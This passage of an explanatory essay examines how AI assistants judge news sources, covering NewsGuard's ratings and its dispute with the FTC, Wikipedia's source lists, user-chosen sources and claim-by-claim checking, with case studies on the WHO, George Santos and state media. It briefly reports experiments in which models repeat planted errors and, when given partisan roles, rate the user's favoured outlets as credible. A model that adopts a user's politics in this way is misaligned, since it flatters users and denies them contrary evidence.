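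Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a similar rule about instructions and more guidance on what to believe. Anthropic suggests in it that Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. In Yang and colleagues' code-runner test, a result with the wrong sign would have been such evidence. Anthropic also asks Claude to follow the evidence even when that means disagreeing with experts. It suggests that Claude should be sceptical of content from low-quality websites, but the constitution doesn't list any, so Claude has to recognise them itself.

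Both documents state aims, but neither shows how often the models achieve them. The experiments with planted errors suggest that a model can have a sensible rule for weighing sources and still repeat what an unreliable source reports.

In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced a change to its own browser extension. When a subscriber opens ChatGPT or Gemini in a browser, the extension now adds a score beside each source that the assistant cites, with a link to NewsGuard's explanation. In the company's example, ChatGPT cited TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension displayed the agency's score of 15 out of 100. NewsGuard wrote that its ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses", which could have given the impression that the developers of the two assistants, rather than the extension's subscribers, had chosen NewsGuard as a rater.

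The announcement describes no role for OpenAI or Google. People without the extension see no scores. The scores appear only after the assistant has chosen and cited its sources, so they can warn the reader but can't improve the answer. NewsGuard separately claims that top AI companies use its data. That could affect which pages an assistant selects, but the claim doesn't establish that ChatGPT or Gemini uses the ratings this way.

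NewsGuard limits its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, to news sources it rates as generally reliable. The chatbot therefore leaves out poorly rated sources, whereas the extension labels them.

### The charge of bias against conservatives

The loudest criticism of NewsGuard comes from the American right. Newsmax, a conservative news network with a low NewsGuard score, has accused the company of bias since 2022. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and soon to be its chairman, wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. A month later he wrote that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass".

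NewsGuard responds that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish a correction. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. NewsGuard also has critics on the left. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued it for defamation in 2023. A court dismissed the case two years later, ruling that the ratings were protected opinion.

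Those three pairs don't settle whether NewsGuard is biased, because NewsGuard picked them. Complaints from both sides don't settle it either, because one side could be right. A lower average score for conservative outlets wouldn't prove bias, since those outlets might in fact publish falsehoods more often than others.

The Vienna-based Complexity Science Hub has publicised a study that found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's ratings. One of the researchers explained that smaller, highly partisan sites tend to lack editorial practices and transparency measures, and that this lowers their scores under NewsGuard's criteria. The finding answers the accusation that analysts mark conservatives down for their opinions, but not the complaint that a system which rewards named editors and correction pages favours established newsrooms, even over small sites that are just as accurate.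 Researchers could test that complaint by having checkers verify a sample of factual claims from sites with high and low transparency scores, without telling them where each claim came from.

### The FTC and NewsGuard

The FTC's legal case concerns collusion, not the fairness of the scores. In May 2025 it demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its rating methods and customer communications. It sent such demands to 17 recipients in all. Ferguson explained in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to use shared lists of unsuitable publishers. Advertisers use such lists to avoid paying for space beside content that could embarrass them.

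NewsGuard produced 41,183 pages of documents but called the demand for them retaliation for its journalism. It also objected to a September 2025 settlement that the FTC made a condition of letting the advertising company Omnicom buy a rival. The settlement restricted Omnicom's use of ratings based on the "veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", and NewsGuard says this restriction shut it out. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026.

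Ferguson replied that the demand couldn't be retaliation, because the FTC had sent similar ones to companies that don't rate news. His point is fair for the investigation as a whole, but it explains less about the Omnicom settlement, whose wording describes what NewsGuard sells.

In April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and settled with them at once. According to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*, the FTC alleged that the agencies had agreed on a common standard for avoiding sites that NewsGuard and others associated with misinformation. For ten years, the orders bar the agencies from directing advertisers' money based on a publisher's accuracy or standards unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to.

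The courts may decide the whole dispute without deciding whether NewsGuard's ratings are biased. An antitrust case of this kind could be sound even if every score were accurate, because the alleged harm comes from rivals agreeing not to compete. A biased score could also be legal because, as NewsGuard itself argues, the First Amendment protects opinions from government punishment whether or not they are fair.

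The FTC withdrew its demand for records in mid-April and said that the new settlements had resolved the matter. NewsGuard disagreed, because the settlements shut it out of more of the advertising market. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continues, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October 2026 the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the company had suffered (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*).

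A similar case is somewhat encouraging for NewsGuard. In 2025, a court blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, and found that "retaliatory animus" had driven the demand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). That finding rested on evidence about Media Matters, so it doesn't establish what motivated the FTC's demand to NewsGuard.

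### Four answers

NewsGuard proposes that trained journalists, rather than governments, secret algorithms or partisan groups, assess each site by published criteria so that people can make up their own minds. But once a developer builds the scores into a search filter, users never see the excluded pages and can't judge them for themselves. If many developers licensed the same database, one mistaken score could remove a publisher from several assistants at once. NewsGuard can reply that it publishes its reasons, invites a response from the publisher and updates its scores, which is more than most search rankings offer. This is a good defence against the charge of secrecy, but it does less to reduce the risk of depending on one rater. Adding a second rater helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

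Wikipedia's editors would leave the question to open argument. They think reliability depends on context, and that people who have tried to use a source in real articles are well placed to discuss it. Nobody needs a credential to take part, and the record stays public. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and became one of its main critics, has called for an end to its source blacklists. He thinks a self-selected group of editors uses them to impose its own outlook. Defenders of the blacklists answer that editors can reopen any entry and are supposed to weigh arguments instead of counting votes. In practice, few readers have the time or patience for these debates, so the few who take part have a disproportionate say.

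A third group would let each user choose which sources to trust. People already pick their own newspapers, and an adult may prefer to be guided by a rater, a church or a trade union. This requires no central list, and a bad choice mostly affects the person who made it. The FTC's advertising settlements follow a similar principle by still letting an advertising agency use accuracy ratings at a client's request.

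Yang and Menczer's experiment with partisan roles illustrates the danger. A model that adopts its user's politics will probably judge the user's favourite outlets to be the credible ones, so the people who most need contrary evidence would be the least likely to get it. Supporters of user control can answer by separating preferences from facts. An assistant could put the user's preferred sources first and still mention that other good evidence contradicts them. This limits the user's control, but without such a limit, two people who ask how many died in an earthquake could get different numbers based on their preferences.

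The remaining answer is to judge each claim by its evidence, since who publishes a claim doesn't change whether it is true. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust took a similar approach, scoring web pages by whether their facts were correct. People who doubt both NewsGuard and Wikipedia may find this answer the most attractive because it seems to need no authority.

However, a model seldom has evidence that didn't come from some publisher. It can't count the dead or visit the front line, so checking one report usually means reading another, and in a data void there may be nothing better to read. Models also judge text poorly on its own merits. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, an opening line about relevance swayed them more than scientific references did. Defenders of this approach can reply that some claims can be checked directly against a court record, a dataset or simple arithmetic, and that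 for the rest, a publisher's record can count as one piece of evidence. That is sensible, but it still requires ratings or something like them.

### An official source that is wrong

On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization posted on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air.

No rating of publishers would have caught this mistake. One false statement barely changes the record of an organisation that publishes thousands, and shouldn't change it much. NewsGuard's first criterion penalises claims that abundant scientific evidence contradicts, but in March 2020 the evidence was still sparse. Wikipedia's guidelines for medical articles favour the positions of major health bodies, so its editors would have had good reason to repeat the claim. Letting users choose their own sources would have helped people who followed the right scientists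 and harmed those who followed someone selling a false cure.

Looking at the evidence would have helped most. On 10 March, 61 people attended a choir practice in Washington state, and investigators later identified 53 cases of COVID-19 among them. This was hard to explain by touch or close contact alone. But it was one outbreak, and a model that abandoned official advice whenever a striking case seemed to contradict it would often be wrong. A better response would have been to attribute the statement to the WHO, describe the contrary evidence and lower the model's confidence. Schuster and colleagues measured a preference for government agencies in language models, which would make that response less likely.

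### A small outlet with a true story

In September 2022, the *North Shore Leader*, a Long Island weekly, questioned the sudden wealth that congressional candidate George Santos had declared. Few people outside the district noticed. Santos won his seat in November, and the *New York Times* published its investigation of his invented life story in December.

For those three months, an assistant that accepted only highly rated national outlets would have missed the story. A filter that admits only approved publishers excludes unrated outlets along with bad ones. An assistant that counted reports would have found only one, in an obscure newspaper. Local readers who chose the *Leader* for themselves would have got the story.

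The story had better evidence than readers might expect from a little-known newspaper, because it drew on the candidate's own financial disclosure. A model could have compared that filing with his previous one without having to trust the newspaper much. Most scoops from obscure outlets don't come with a public document, and many are false. If an assistant can't check any of the evidence, it can still report that one local newspaper has made the allegation and that no other outlet has confirmed it.

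### A country with a state-controlled press

If the government controls every large outlet in a country, an assistant that excludes state media will have little information about a new tax or a change to the train timetable, while one that accepts state media will repeat propaganda about wars and protests. NewsGuard's criteria partly address this, since a government-owned outlet can fail the first criterion if it quotes its owner's false claims accurately but uncritically. But NewsGuard still gives each outlet a single score, so TASS gets the same 15 whether it is reporting a victory or the text of a decree.

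Independent journalists can also lose points under the criteria. A site that withholds its writers' names because the police might arrest them loses 5 of a possible 100 points, which NewsGuard acknowledges as a weakness. The loss is small, but an exiled newsroom may also have to conceal its donors and editors, and would then lose another 12.5 points.

Wikipedia's list handles state media better because its entries can include conditions. Its editors consider Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, generally reliable for routine facts and for the government's own positions, but not for subjects in which the government has a stake. An assistant could follow that rule only if it recognised those subjects, and it would need similar entries for hundreds of lesser-known agencies. Letting users choose their own sources does little for people whose government blocks the alternatives.

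Some evidence doesn't depend on the local press, such as satellite images, other countries' trade figures and admissions that embarrass the government. When no such evidence is available, the assistant can at least say whose claim it is passing on. Claude did this in GDI's test when it noted that every report of Volnoye's capture came from Russian state media. It didn't need a score out of 100 to do that, but it did need to know who controlled the outlets.
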